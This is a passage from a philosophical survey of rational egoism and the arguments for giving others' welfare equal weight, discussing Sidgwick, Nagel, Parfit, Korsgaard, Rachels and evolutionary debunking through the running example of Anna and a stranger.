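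Korsgaard then asks what makes the principle egoistic. "Prudence" combines two ideas, which she calls balancing and particularity. Balancing means considering how pursuing one project will affect all of one's others. Reason plausibly requires this, but it isn't selfish, because Anna's projects may include helping strangers. Particularity is the idea that the good Anna pursues should be her own, and Korsgaard finds no neutral argument for it.

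- *Counting only desires about oneself.* Someone full of remorse may want to suffer, and a scientist may want to be the one who cures cancer even if she never benefits. Both desires are about the self, but neither is a desire for one's own good.
- *Aiming at the pleasure of believing that one's desires are satisfied.* Korsgaard repeats a story that John Rawls told his students. The devil offers a man leaving for war a choice. Either his family will flourish while he hears that they are miserable, or they will be miserable while he hears that they are flourishing. He will forget having chosen. If he aims at his own feeling of satisfaction he will choose his family's misery, although the good news would please him only because he loves them.
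- *Counting the actual satisfaction of desires, weighted by their strength.* Korsgaard accepts that this gives a recognizably egoistic principle. But to measure a person's good by the intensity of her desires is to adopt a particular theory of the good, which Korsgaard traces to the British empiricists of the eighteenth century.

She concludes that egoism is a "dogmatic rationalist view". She claims only that egoists can't defend it on the grounds they usually give, not that it is incoherent. Her criticism applies most directly to economists and philosophers who measure a person's good by that person's desires. An egoist who identifies welfare with pleasure can admit from the start, as Sidgwick did, that egoism is a substantive claim about reasons, and so loses only the presumption in favour of egoism.

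Instrumental rationality and egoism can recommend different acts, since Anna may prefer, on balance, that the stranger have the 10 units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism regards this conflict as a major problem for egoists, but notes that utilitarians face it too when an agent doesn't care about other people.

### The separateness of persons

A substantive principle needs a defence against the charge of arbitrariness. Someone who claimed that we should maximize the welfare of blue-eyed people would have to explain what is special about them, and the egoist must likewise explain singling out just one person. The encyclopedia considers the reply that preferences can make a distinction non-arbitrary, as when a shopper buys anchovies rather than broccoli because she likes anchovies and hates broccoli. But merely liking blue-eyed people wouldn't justify favouring them.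 The reply would also give no reason for self-interest to anyone who didn't care about their own welfare. Egoists do better to say that some distinctions need no further justification. When someone explains a choice by saying "it will make me better off", we don't usually ask why that matters.

Sidgwick gave the best-known defence of this kind to support his concession that nobody can prove the egoist wrong. He wrote that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that each of us is concerned with our own existence in a way that we aren't with anyone else's. He denies that anyone can prove the distinction irrelevant, but he doesn't try to prove that it is relevant.

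Each person has their own history and memories, and perhaps special access to their own mind, but utilitarians accept all of this, so a positive argument for egoism would need more. Sidgwick may have meant that an individual's own point of view is a natural place to reason from, and so is the point of view of the universe. But individuals also belong to families, countries and a species, so he would then need to explain why these intermediate points of view are arbitrary, as he believed.

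Brink developed the thought further in *Sidgwick and the Rationale for Rational Egoism* (1992), using the idea of compensation. Suppose Anna gives up 3 units today in order to have 10 next year. She is compensated for her sacrifice because she receives the benefit herself. If she gives up 3 units so that a stranger gains 10, the totals are the same but she is not compensated. This explains how an egoist can be neutral about when a benefit comes while caring a great deal about who receives it. It also gives the egoist an answer to Sidgwick's question about why she should care about her own future feelings.

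Compensation makes the egoist's attitudes fit together, but it doesn't show that uncompensated sacrifices are unreasonable. A utilitarian agrees that nobody will repay Anna and denies that anybody needs to. To reach egoism we must add that a person has reason to bear a cost only if she gets something back, and this is very close to egoism itself. The stranger is a separate person too. If Anna keeps her 3 units, the stranger goes without 10 and receives nothing in return. If what matters is that people should not lose out uncompensated, Anna should prefer the smaller loss, which is hers. The egoist has to object specifically to her own uncompensated losses. (The argument also assumes that being the same person over time is what makes later benefits count as repayment, an assumption that the philosopher Derek Parfit attacked.)

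Another version of the argument rests on consciousness. Roger Crisp argued in *Reasons and the Good* (2006) that each of us has a separate capacity for experience, which gives us a special reason to promote the enjoyment and reduce the suffering that come through it. Paytas (2015), in *Bound to Aim at Good Generally*, replies that a nationalist could reason in the same way. A foreigner is still a foreigner however close I am to her, but this doesn't justify favouring my compatriots. Most people find it far more plausible that they have reason to favour themselves than that they have reason to favour their compatriots. Paytas suggests this is because nearly everyone cares more about themselves than about strangers, while fewer people feel so strongly about their nation. If he is right, our confidence in self-interest may be based more on what we care about than on what we have reason to do.

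### Evolutionary debunking

An evolutionary debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by showing that natural selection would have led us to hold it whether or not it was true. The philosopher Sharon Street used one against the view that there are objective truths about value. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argued that one way of answering Street also resolves Sidgwick's dualism in favour of impartiality. They think natural selection gave us a general ability to reason because it helped us survive, and that we can also use this ability to grasp truths that have no survival value. They take universal benevolence to be one of these truths, but think egoism appeals to us because natural selection would have favoured it whether or not it was true.

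De Lazari-Radek and Singer developed the argument in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out roughly as follows.

1. Believing in rational egoism increases a person's reproductive success, whether or not egoism is true.
2. So egoism would seem true on reflection even if it were false, and the fact that it seems true does not support it.
3. Believing in an impartial principle such as utilitarianism does not increase reproductive success.
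4. So the fact that an impartial principle seems true on reflection can still support it.

Without the last two steps, the argument would give no reason to prefer benevolence. Even if all four steps succeed, they don't show that egoism is false. Kahane (2014) stresses in *Evolution and Impartiality* that debunking arguments only remove our justification for a belief.

The first step is doubtful. Crisp (2025), in a paper also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, points out that we should expect natural selection to favour concern for oneself and one's relatives, not pure egoism. A strict egoist would let her own child die if saving the child would reduce her own welfare overall, so she would tend to leave fewer descendants. Kahane adds that outright egoists would probably have done badly in the small, close communities of our ancestors, so evolution may even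 explain why most people reject egoism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that what egoism recommends is at least much closer to family loyalty than what utilitarianism recommends. But according to the encyclopedia, family loyalty and egoism can conflict sharply, and no plausible argument leads from one to the other, so doubts about family loyalty need not extend to egoism.

If this objection is right, the debunking argument undermines moderate partiality more than it undermines egoism. Evolution would produce roughly the view Anna holds if she gives strangers a weight of 0.5 and her family a higher weight, rather than the view she holds if she gives everyone else a weight of 0.

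Other critics attack the third step by arguing that benevolence has a suspicious origin too. Kahane had earlier suggested that people arrive at impartial concern by extending their concern for relatives and for those who return favours, in order to be consistent. Any doubts about that narrower concern would then apply to impartial concern as well. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that people can reach benevolence in other ways, for example from Sidgwick's axioms. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, also argues that benevolence is open to debunking, drawing on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that moral judgments typically begin as emotional reactions and that the reasoning comes afterwards.

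Kahane's main objection concerns pain. Universal benevolence requires us to give equal weight to everyone's good, but we can't apply it without knowing what is good for people. The belief that pain is bad is among the easiest to explain by natural selection, since a creature that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore face a dilemma. If an evolutionary explanation undermines a belief, we lose our justification for thinking that pain is bad. Anna would then know that she should count the stranger's good as much as her own, but would have no grounds for thinking that relieving his pain would benefit him. If careful reflection can rescue the belief that pain is bad, people who believe in favouring themselves can appeal to it too.

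De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that *believing* pain is bad gives no reproductive advantage, since pain already motivates us to avoid it. As the encyclopedia notes, the same seems true of egoism, because people look after themselves without needing a theory. Paytas has the better reply that people have strong intuitions both for and against favouring themselves, so it is reasonable to ask which intuition has the less reliable source. Nobody has a competing intuition that pain isn't bad, so the evolutionary origin of that belief gives us no reason to change our minds. But this makes the evolutionary explanation only a tie-breaker, and it supports benevolence only if it fits egoism better than it fits benevolence.

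Andes also thinks debunking is irrelevant, given what de Lazari-Radek and Singer believe about reason. They agree with Sidgwick that we can grasp some fundamental principles by rational intuition, and that a belief can be rational even if it has a causal explanation. An egoist can say the same about her own principle. Crisp compares this to arithmetic, where the evolutionary usefulness of mathematical ability doesn't undermine our belief that 7 + 5 = 12. Andes concludes that either both egoism and utilitarianism are open to debunking or neither is, so Sidgwick's dualism remains.

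### Why philosophers stopped defending egoism

Egoism went out of fashion long before this debate. Sidgwick regarded it as undefeated, but in 1939 W. D. Ross described the view that we should seek only our own pleasure as out of date. Shaver finds that many of the arguments made against egoism in the intervening years were poor. F. H. Hayward, writing in 1901, thought it an abuse of language to say that one ought to seek one's own happiness, because "ought" implies some higher ideal. An egoist can reply that she is using "ought" only for what she has reason to do. Prichard argued that someone lying in bed who thinks of what he would gain by getting up early might become more willing to get up, but wouldn't be convinced that he had a duty to. An egoist can reply that he has a reason to get up whether or not he feels like it, and that she need not call this a moral duty.

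Shaver thinks a different argument best explains the decline. He calls it the grounds objection, and it has two parts:

- There are reasons to do something other than that it would maximize one's own self-interest.
- Sometimes what makes an act right is one of these other reasons.

The objection would stand even if egoists always recommended the right act. If an egoist could prove that rescuing a drowning child always benefits the rescuer, she would still have to deny that the child's death would, by itself, be any reason to attempt a rescue. Prichard and Ross had weakened the argument by often writing as if self-interest gave no reasons at all. A. C. Ewing stated it better, allowing that one's own happiness is a good reason for acting and denying only that it is the sole reason. He also suggested that egoism had been popular because philosophers like to bring everything under a single principle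 and, once they find one kind of consideration that obviously matters, are tempted to explain all the others by it.

An egoist can object that this begs the question, since she denies that any other reasons exist. Shaver replies that most of us are confident that benefiting another person is a reason to act, so the egoist needs an argument that we are mistaken. Historically, egoists nearly always relied on psychological egoism, which is false. Alison Hills raised a subtler worry in *The Beloved Self* (2010). Utilitarians and Kantians agree that we have reason to help people in need, but they explain this reason so differently that their agreement may be superficial. Shaver answers that people can agree that a reason exists but disagree about why, and that both groups think it would be bad if the person in need died.

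These are good grounds for rejecting egoism, although they fall short of a refutation. Shaver admits that the objection gives egoists no reason to change their minds if they don't share the intuition behind it. He is also cautious about why later philosophers set egoism aside, because few of them explained their reasons. The First World War and the decline of belief in an afterlife where God rewards virtue may have played a part.

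The grounds objection supports a much weaker conclusion than equal weight. If it succeeds, Anna should give the stranger's welfare a weight above 0, but that doesn't determine whether a gain of 10 units for the stranger outweighs her own loss.

### Weighing self-interest against other people's welfare

If self-interest and other people's welfare both provide reasons, perhaps we can weigh them against each other. Crisp took this view in *Reasons and the Good*, and Parfit took a similar one in *On What Matters* (2011). Paytas discusses both at length.

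Crisp uses two cases in which you must go through one of two doors to avoid an extremely painful electric shock. In the first, door A gives you a slight twinge in the leg, while door B spares you the twinge but gives an unseen stranger an extremely painful shock. Crisp thinks you clearly have most reason to choose door A, so egoism is false. In the second, door A gives you a significant shock and door B gives the stranger a shock of the same intensity. Crisp thinks you have decisive reason to choose door B. If he is right, equal weight is also false, since it implies the doors are equally good.

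Parfit's examples involve higher stakes. He thought it would be irrational to save oneself from a minute of discomfort instead of saving a million people from death or agony. But he also thought he would have sufficient reason to save his own life rather than the lives of several strangers.

Neither philosopher believed that there is a precise truth about how much extra weight self-interest has, and their examples are consistent with a wide range of weights. In Crisp's second case, you would choose door B if you gave others' interests any weight below 1, even 0.99. In his first case, if the twinge is a hundredth as bad as the shock, you would choose door A at any weight above 0.01. Anna needs a weight above 0.3 to give when the stranger would gain 10, so Crisp's cases don't settle what she should do.

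Parfit's example about lives suggests a much lower weight. If "several" means five, and each person would lose equally by dying, saving oneself is the better choice only if others have a weight below 0.2. At a weight of 0.2, the stranger's 10 units would count for 2, and Anna would keep her 3. But Parfit said only that saving oneself is reasonable, not that saving the others would be a mistake. He may also have thought that people can give themselves this much priority only when their lives are at stake.

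To compare the views, suppose for illustration that one middle position gives others a fixed weight of 0.5 and another treats every weight from 0.2 to 1 as reasonable.

| Stranger's gain (Anna's cost is 3) | Egoism | Fixed weight of 0.5 | Any weight from 0.2 to 1 | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | keep | give | give | give |
| 10 | keep | give | either | give |
| 4 | keep | keep | either | give |
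| 2 | keep | keep | keep | keep |

The difference between the two middle columns reflects a real disagreement. According to Paytas, Crisp's view implies that it can be irrational to sacrifice oneself for the greater good, while Parfit suggested that such sacrifices might always be rationally permissible.

These middle positions fit most people's judgments better than egoism or equal weight does, but they are harder to justify. Paytas argues that the more importance Crisp gives to the separateness of persons, the harder it is to explain how a stranger's pain could ever outweigh one's own, or why one weighting should be better than another. Parfit appealed instead to psychological connections, such as the memories, desires and intentions that link a person to her future self. But he also argued that wanting something is not in itself a reason to pursue it, so Paytas asks why sharing a desire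 with one's future self should be a reason to favour oneself.

Hills (2003), in *The Significance of the Dualism of Practical Reason*, denies that a compromise, such as a utilitarianism with some bias towards oneself, solves Sidgwick's problem. When people think about what to do as individuals, it can seem that only their own happiness matters, and when they take an impartial view, it can seem that only everyone's happiness does. The compromise captures neither thought. It is a third theory, and its supporters would still have to show an egoist that rejecting it is unreasonable.

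In his 2025 paper, Crisp himself is less confident than he was that reason supports favouring himself when the only question is whether he or another innocent person does better. He still finds it undeniable that, other things being equal, there is a reason to produce more happiness. He imagines visiting two planets, one where rational beings are willing to throw away value for no reason and another where they are entirely unselfish and attach no importance to who benefits. Crisp thinks the first group's rationality is more open to doubt. He doesn't offer this as a settled conclusion, because he thinks philosophers should suspend judgment when equally capable people disagree with them. If the unselfish beings are not irrational, then Anna makes no mistake when she gives up 3 units so that a stranger can gain 3.1, though keeping them might not be a mistake either.

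## From care for one's own future to care for other people

Egoists already make sacrifices for someone who is in some ways a different person. If Anna is prudent, she will give up 3 units today to have 10 in thirty years, even though by then she may have different tastes, friends and opinions. Several philosophers have tried to extend this kind of prudence, which the egoist accepts, to other people. If a benefit matters just as much when it comes at another time, perhaps it also matters just as much when it goes to somebody else.

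In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick observes that if utilitarians must explain why anyone should sacrifice their own happiness for another person's, egoists should have to explain why anyone should sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future. Egoists should also have to explain why a person should care more about her own future feelings than about other people's. He thought this was especially hard for followers of David Hume, who held that when we look inside ourselves we find sensations, feelings and thoughts but never a self that has them. On that view, Anna is a series of experiences, and the permanent "I" is a fiction. Sidgwick asked why one part of the series should be concerned with another part any more than with any other series. He noted that people usually think of Hume's psychology as favorable to egoism.

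Anna could answer the question in two ways that an egoist would dislike. She might decide to care about other people's feelings as much as her own future ones, or to care about neither. An argument from prudence to benevolence has to lead her to care about other people without giving her an equally good reason to stop caring about her own future.

### Nagel's argument

Nagel (1970), in *The possibility of altruism*, argued that altruism is a requirement of reason and doesn't depend on sympathy. Adrian Piper explains in *Nagel's Internalism* that by pure altruism Nagel meant that one person's interest directly influences another's action, simply because that interest gives the other person a reason to act. Nagel discusses prudence first because, as Piper points out, altruistic reasons depend on self-interested ones. Anna can't act to benefit the stranger unless the stranger already has interests,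 so we first need to know how interests give rise to reasons.

Nagel rejected the common view that Anna's future needs can move her today only through some desire she has today, such as a desire for her life to go well. Knowing that she will need a warm coat in January is enough to give Anna a reason to buy one in the July sales, even if she feels no anxiety about the cold. We can say that she wants to buy the coat, but she wants to because she sees the reason. (If "desire" just means whatever moves a person to act, then it is trivial that desires always move us, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on altruism.) Her need in January gives her a reason in July because she regards the present as merely one time among others. If she saw no reason to prepare for January, she would be treating the present as the only real time.

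Nagel's argument for altruism has the same structure, with persons in place of times. He called agent-relative reasons "subjective" and agent-neutral ones "objective". Applied to Anna, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. Anna can think about herself from two standpoints. From the personal standpoint she is "I". From the impersonal standpoint she is a woman called Anna, one person among others who are equally real.
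2. When she judges from the personal standpoint that she has a reason to relieve her headache, she accepts a justification for relieving it, and this can move her to act.
3. She should be able to make the same judgment about the same woman from the impersonal standpoint. Nothing about the situation has changed, and she has only set aside the thought that she is Anna.
4. If all reasons are agent-relative, she can't do this. She can observe that Anna has a reason to relieve Anna's headache, but from the impersonal standpoint this observation gives her no justification for wanting the headache to stop.
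5. Her two views of herself therefore come apart, and in practice she treats herself as real in a way that nobody else is. Nagel regarded this as a practical form of solipsism, the belief that one's own mind is the only one.
6. She can avoid it only by accepting that her reasons are agent-neutral. The stranger's headache then gives her a reason to act as well.

Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, restates Nagel's idea with a more familiar example. Suppose I am tormenting a stranger and somebody asks how I would like it if someone did that to me. I would resent it as well as dislike it, and resentment involves the thought that my tormentor has a reason to stop, simply because I don't like what he is doing. But to him I am just some stranger. So I must think that anyone's suffering gives other people reasons, in which case my victim's suffering gives me a reason to stop.

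If all reasons are agent-neutral, Anna can't have an additional reason to favour herself. Her gain of 3 units and the stranger's gain of 10 give her reasons of the same kind, so she should choose the larger gain, even if nobody will know what she chose and the stranger can never repay her. Nagel's argument therefore aims to show that her interests and the stranger's have equal weight, which few arguments from self-interest attempt.

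A gap remains when the benefits go to several people. Korsgaard distinguishes two ways to understand agent-neutral value. On the first, happiness is good in itself, independently of anyone's concerns, and two people's happiness is naturally better than one's. On the second, which she prefers, things are good because they are good for somebody, and we come to share each other's reasons through our relations with each other. If so, it is natural to deny that we can add up different people's goods, because the total isn't good for anyone. Suppose Anna could give up her 3 units so that ten strangers get 1 unit each. She might accept that each stranger's unit gives her a reason and still deny that the ten units together outweigh her 3, whereas Sidgwick's principle requires her to add them up.

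### How an egoist can answer Nagel

An egoist need not accept Nagel and Korsgaard's interpretation of resentment. Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, suggests that an egoist who is being tormented could think it would be good if the tormentor stopped, because the victim is *her* and not because the victim is a person. She can also recognise that other people are real by accepting that their interests are good for them, just as hers are good for her. Like the egoist who escapes Sidgwick's proof, she claims only that her happiness matters from her own point of view.

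The solipsism argument depends on its third step, that Anna must be able to make the same practical judgment without knowing which person she is. An egoist can say that this knowledge makes all the difference. Imagine a hiker in thick fog with a perfect map. The map shows every path and every cliff, and finding out that she is standing at the north gate adds nothing to it. But it can completely change which way she ought to walk. Similarly, Anna might know all the impersonal facts, including how much the stranger's head hurts, and need to know that she is Anna before she can tell what to do. She doesn't have to believe that the stranger is any less real. (The hiker's aim of getting herself home is already agent-relative, so the example doesn't show that such aims are reasonable, only that having them isn't a form of solipsism.)

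Piper also doubts that seeing others as equally real would reliably lead people to help. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* she re-examines Nagel's claim that judging something to be a reason includes accepting a justification for acting on it. She says of his example of a wasp landing on someone else's hamburger that the other person's danger may fill our attention and move us to shout a warning. But vivid awareness of other people's needs can also overwhelm us and make us withdraw. This is mainly an objection to Nagel's account of motivation, since someone who withdraws may still have had a reason to help.

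### What Nagel withdrew

Korsgaard describes Nagel's gradual retreat. In a postscript to *The possibility of altruism*, he wrote that the argument establishes only that there is an agent-neutral reason corresponding to every agent-relative one. The agent-relative reason might still have some independent force. Anna may then have an extra reason to want her 3 units because they are hers, and equal weight requires that she have no such reason.

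In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel also gave up the claim that every agent-relative reason has an agent-neutral counterpart. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro may have a good reason to climb it, but this doesn't give the rest of us a reason to help. He thought that some reasons that come from obligations to one's family also lack a neutral counterpart, as do moral restrictions such as the one against lying, which apply even when a lie would have better results. Korsgaard believes he was responding to criticisms of utilitarianism, especially Bernard Williams's complaint that it leaves people no room for the commitments that make their lives their own. Nagel still thought that severe pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it. But he now agreed with Sidgwick that no completely general argument about reasons can derive the neutral value of pleasure and pain from their relative value.

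Michael Ridge's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons says that Nagel abandoned the original argument because of objections Nicholas Sturgeon published in 1974. Ridge calls the argument ingenious and suggests that Nagel may have given up too early. He also points out that if the argument worked, it would refute egoism and arguably also rule out any basic reason to favour one's own children or to keep one's own hands clean. A parent who is confident that she has a special reason to feed her own child therefore has grounds to doubt one of Nagel's premises, even if she can't tell which.

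Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, a paper in an undergraduate philosophy journal, tries to revive the argument without relying on Nagel's claims about the language of reasons. Thomas imagines an impersonal, all-knowing observer who controls everyone's actions. The observer knows what it is like to be A and what it is like to be B, including each one's sense of being himself, and has no reason to favour either. If the observer then "jumps" into A's mind, it seems to learn that it is A. Thomas concludes that there is no new fact here that could justify favouring A, because the observer already knew that A experiences being A.

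The hiker is a problem for this version too, because learning where she is changes what she should do without adding a fact to the map. Thomas also stresses that the observer merely lacks a reason to treat people unequally, which is different from having a reason to promote everyone's interests. An observer that cared about nobody would be just as impartial. So even if the thought experiment shows that Anna's interests and the stranger's have equal weight, it doesn't show that the weight is more than zero.

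### Parfit on times and persons

In *Reasons and persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that egoism, which he called the self-interest theory, is open to attack from two sides because it is neutral about when a benefit comes but not about who gets it.

Egoism faces one attack from morality and another from the present-aim theory, on which a person has most reason to do whatever best satisfies her present desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism uses a pension to show how egoism differs from the present-aim theory. Suppose I will want a good pension when I am old but don't want one now, and my life as a whole would go better if I started saving. Egoism requires me to save, but the present-aim theory does not.

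We can compare the positions by supposing that Anna adds up everyone's gains at every time, after multiplying each gain *g* by a weight *w* for the person who receives it and a weight *d* for the time when it comes:

*V* = sum of (*w* × *d* × *g*) over all persons and times

The table uses a simplified version of the present-aim theory, in which Anna now wants only her own present welfare. Her present desires might also include other people's welfare or her own welfare in old age.

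| View | Anna now | Anna later | Others now | Others later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-aim theory (simplified) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Egoism | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Concern for everyone's present | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rational benevolence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the egoist answers the present-aim theorist by arguing that the pension is worth having because only the amount of good matters, not when it comes. A utilitarian will agree, and add that if only the amount matters, it can't matter who gets it. The egoist might answer the utilitarian that a reason for *her* has to come from her own good. But that helps the present-aim theorist, who can say that a reason for her *now* has to come from what she wants now.

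Parfit supported the comparison with an analogy between "I" and "now". What the words refer to depends on who uses them and when, and someone deciding what to do is always asking "What should I do now?" He concluded that a theory should treat the two alike. But in a passage quoted by Rachels, he admitted that the analogy "holds only at a formal level", because particular times don't resemble particular people. Rachels thinks the analogy needs more work, since it would persuade only an egoist who already cares about the form that deliberation takes. Brink uses his compensation argument to try to say how times and people differ in substance.

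Even if the analogy between "I" and "now" holds, it doesn't favour benevolence. It is an objection to treating times one way and persons another, and Anna can meet it by ceasing to care about her future. Parfit himself did not conclude that reason requires impartiality. According to *Parfit's P*, he thought we should reject the self-interest theory and accept the critical present-aim theory, a family of views, and he left open which of several versions is correct. A critical version can hold that some desires are irrational and others are rationally required. If concern for strangers is one of the required desires, Anna ought to give up her 3 units, but the analogy doesn't show that such concern is required.

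The argument is more effective against the presumption in favour of egoism. The present-aim theory requires less than egoism does, and someone who doesn't care about her pension can ask the egoist the same sceptical questions that the egoist asks the utilitarian.

### Personal identity

Parfit's other argument returns to Sidgwick's question about the series of feelings. It concerns what makes a future person *me*, and whether that is my reason to care about her. The encyclopedia's entry on egoism explains it with an imaginary operation. Surgeons transplant half of Anna's brain into a new body and destroy her old body. The woman who wakes up has Anna's memories, character and goals, and it seems reasonable for Anna to care about her as she cares about herself. Now suppose the surgeons put each half into a different body, and two women, Beth and Clara, wake up with Anna's memories and character.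 They lead separate lives, so they are two people, and Anna can't be identical to both.

Still, it seems reasonable for Anna to care specially about both of them. She wouldn't try to ensure that only one woke up. Her relation to Beth is the same as her relation to the survivor of the simpler operation, so if her concern for Beth doesn't depend on identity, neither does her concern for that survivor. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connection, through such things as memories and intentions, and continuity, meaning overlapping chains of these connections. On the opposing view, which *Can you be selfish without a self?* calls the "further fact" theory, being the same person involves something more, perhaps a soul.

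Psychological connection comes in degrees, whereas identity is all or nothing. Anna at 25 may have little in common with Anna at 85, and may remember things she will have forgotten by then. If special concern depends on these connections, she may have less reason to feel it for her distant future. The egoist's rule that all parts of one's life count equally would then lose its support.

An egoist can reply that continuity is enough for special concern. Suppose that Anna at 55 remembers being 25, and at 85 she remembers being 55 but nothing about being 25. A chain of memories still links all three ages, so Anna could have reason to care about every part of it. A defender of Parfit might point to young people who dread turning into someone they would dislike, and who feel no special concern for that person. But other people do care about future selves to whom they are linked only indirectly.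 The encyclopedia's entry therefore concludes that our intuitions about special concern can't settle what that concern depends on.

Even if Parfit is right, his view affects Anna's concern for her own future more than her concern for the stranger. Suppose she cares about her future selves in proportion to how closely they are connected to her, and gives her self forty years from now a weight of 0.2. She will no longer give up 3 units today to gain 10 then, because the 10 now count for only 2. The stranger's weight is still 0. Parfit's view might also give her reason to care specially about other people who are psychologically connected to her now. But she has no such connection to a stranger with whom she shares no memories or plans, so this special concern would fall well short of including everyone.

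To reach equal weight, we need to add that Anna has a reason to care about future experiences in general, and that this reason gives her no special concern for her own. *Nothing matters in survival* (Rachels and Alter, 2005) defends the second half of this claim, arguing without any theory of what persons are that nothing about our continued existence justifies special concern for ourselves. After rejecting several arguments for special concern, Rachels and Alter rest their conclusion on simplicity. Simplicity is a weak guide here, because someone who cared about nobody's future would have an even simpler view. The first half of the claim, that future pain and pleasure matter at all, needs a separate argument.

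A more radical approach denies that Anna and the stranger are two subjects. Schopenhauer held that every ego is really identical with every other, which he thought followed from Kant's view that space and time belong only to appearances. If he was right, giving up 3 units so that the stranger gains 10 is ordinary prudence, and an egoist who is neutral between all the experiences she will ever have should give equal weight to everyone's. This reasoning would apply even to secret gifts and to people who can never repay her. But it relies on a metaphysical claim that few people accept, and it replaces concern for others with self-interest that includes everyone. It also fits badly with Parfit's argument. If identity isn't what matters even within one life, learning that she is identical to the stranger need not give Anna a reason to care about him, since she will never remember or anticipate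 his experiences from the inside.

### The argument from introspection

Nagel's *The limits of objectivity* describes a man in hospital with severe burns. He understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his groaning neighbour has the same reason. But he asks how the neighbour's pain could give *him* any reason to want the neighbour to have a painkiller. Nagel calls the question crazy. Most people will agree, but an egoist asks this question too and will want an argument.

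Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, examines several arguments that Nagel's work suggests, each meant to show that a reason to end my pain is a reason for everybody. He finds that all but one "fail utterly". One that fails, the argument from dissociation, relies on the fact that my pain still seems bad when I reflect on it without thinking of it as mine. Another, the argument from inability, is that my pain would seem bad even if I were unable to think about its relation to me. Rachels's earlier dissertation, *Hedonic Value*, contains a reply that applies to both. Someone who thinks that pain is bad only for the person who has it can agree that her pain would still seem dreadful if she forgot who she was, because she would only have lost the knowledge of whom it was dreadful for.

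The survivor is the argument from introspection, which Rachels thinks provides "some grounds" for rejecting egoism. The dissertation gives what appears to be an early version of it:

1. My most basic evidence that pain is bad comes from experiencing it.
2. When I am in severe pain, what seems bad to me is the experience itself. Whether I notice that it is mine has no bearing on this judgment.
3. The egoist and I agree that I have a reason to end my pain. We should base this belief on the most basic evidence, which supports the judgment "this pain is bad" and not "my pain is bad".
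4. So I have a reason to end the pain because something bad would stop.
5. It would stop just as completely if another person ended it, so other people have the same reason.
6. The same reasoning applies to their pain, which therefore gives me a reason to end it.

Sidgwick asks the egoist to take up the point of view of the universe, but Rachels asks her only to look carefully at her own headache. If she insists that "it is mine" is part of her reason, Rachels answers that she can't find this in the experience that first convinced her pain was bad.

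The weak point is the inference that because the experience of pain makes no reference to the sufferer, the reason it provides makes none either. Someone who looks through a window and thinks "it's raining" may not be thinking about where she is, but it doesn't follow that it is raining everywhere. Similarly, "this pain is bad" might be true only in relation to the sufferer, who has no need to mention herself because she never introspects anyone else's pain. Rachels could answer that we have other evidence that rain is local, but no such evidence that the badness of pain is relative to the sufferer. That reply seems fair, but the argument then depends on which view has better support, and an egoist who finds her principle self-evident will think she has some evidence of her own. Rachels's modest verdict is therefore more appropriate than a claim to have refuted her.

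The argument begins with severe pain, so it covers only part of welfare. Rachels extends it by analogy, arguing that if severe pains are bad for everyone to some degree, milder pains should be too, and intense pleasures should be good. Someone who thinks that welfare also includes knowledge, friendship or getting what one wants would need a separate argument for those goods. That argument might fail, since in Nagel's example, reaching the summit of Kilimanjaro matters to the climber without obviously mattering to anybody else. The argument from pain also applies to any creature that can suffer, including animals that cannot reason about what they owe each other.

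It also leaves open whether Anna has a further reason to favour herself. Rachels describes a spectrum of views, from those that let people give their own interests slightly more weight to full egoism, and argues that nobody has given good grounds for any of them. He rejects the appeal to the separateness of persons for much the same reason as Paytas. Our strongest desires are usually for our own welfare, but Rachels follows Bishop Butler in distinguishing a desire's power from its authority. He also considers the idea that we have a special reason not to go against our deepest desires, and objects that some people's deepest desires are bad.

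Equal weight therefore requires both that pain gives everyone the same reason to relieve it and that nothing gives the sufferer an extra reason. Introspection supports the first claim, but Rachels defends the second mainly by criticizing the arguments against it. Someone who finds it obvious that she may spare herself an hour of agony rather than spare a stranger an hour and five minutes will not feel she needs an argument for this.

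## Consistency arguments from moral language and from agency

Rachels asks an egoist to examine her own pain, but she can reply that she finds something different from what Rachels describes. Consistency arguments are meant to rule out this kind of reply. Their proponents start from judgments the egoist already makes and aim to show that these commit her to taking other people into account. R. M. Hare bases this commitment on the meaning of moral words, Alan Gewirth on what anyone who acts must want, and Christine Korsgaard on the nature of reasons. If any of them is right, Anna is inconsistent when she keeps her 3 units, however little she cares about the stranger.

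### Universal reasons and agent-neutral reasons

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) sets out the standard objection to arguments of this kind. If I think that my desires give me reasons, consistency may force me to admit that yours give you reasons in the same way, but it doesn't force me to treat your reasons as mine.

The objection works because a reason can be universal without being agent-neutral, like the reason to phone one's own friends. Suppose Anna accepts that Anna has reason to promote Anna's welfare. Her name can't be what matters, so she has to generalize, and she can do so in two ways:

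- For any person *p*, *p* has reason to promote *p*'s welfare.
- For any persons *p* and *q*, *p* has reason to promote *q*'s welfare.

Both principles are universal, but the first is the egoist's principle and only the second is agent-neutral. The second entails the first, because *q* may be the same person as *p*, but the first doesn't entail the second. Consistency requires Anna to treat like cases alike. Her relation to her own welfare is like the stranger's relation to his, so she must grant that he has reason to look after himself. But her relation to the stranger's welfare is different, so consistency doesn't require her to grant that she has reason to look after him.

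(Looking for a repeated variable in the principle is one of three main ways in which philosophers have drawn this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds faults in all three but thinks that a slightly modified version of this one avoids most of them.)

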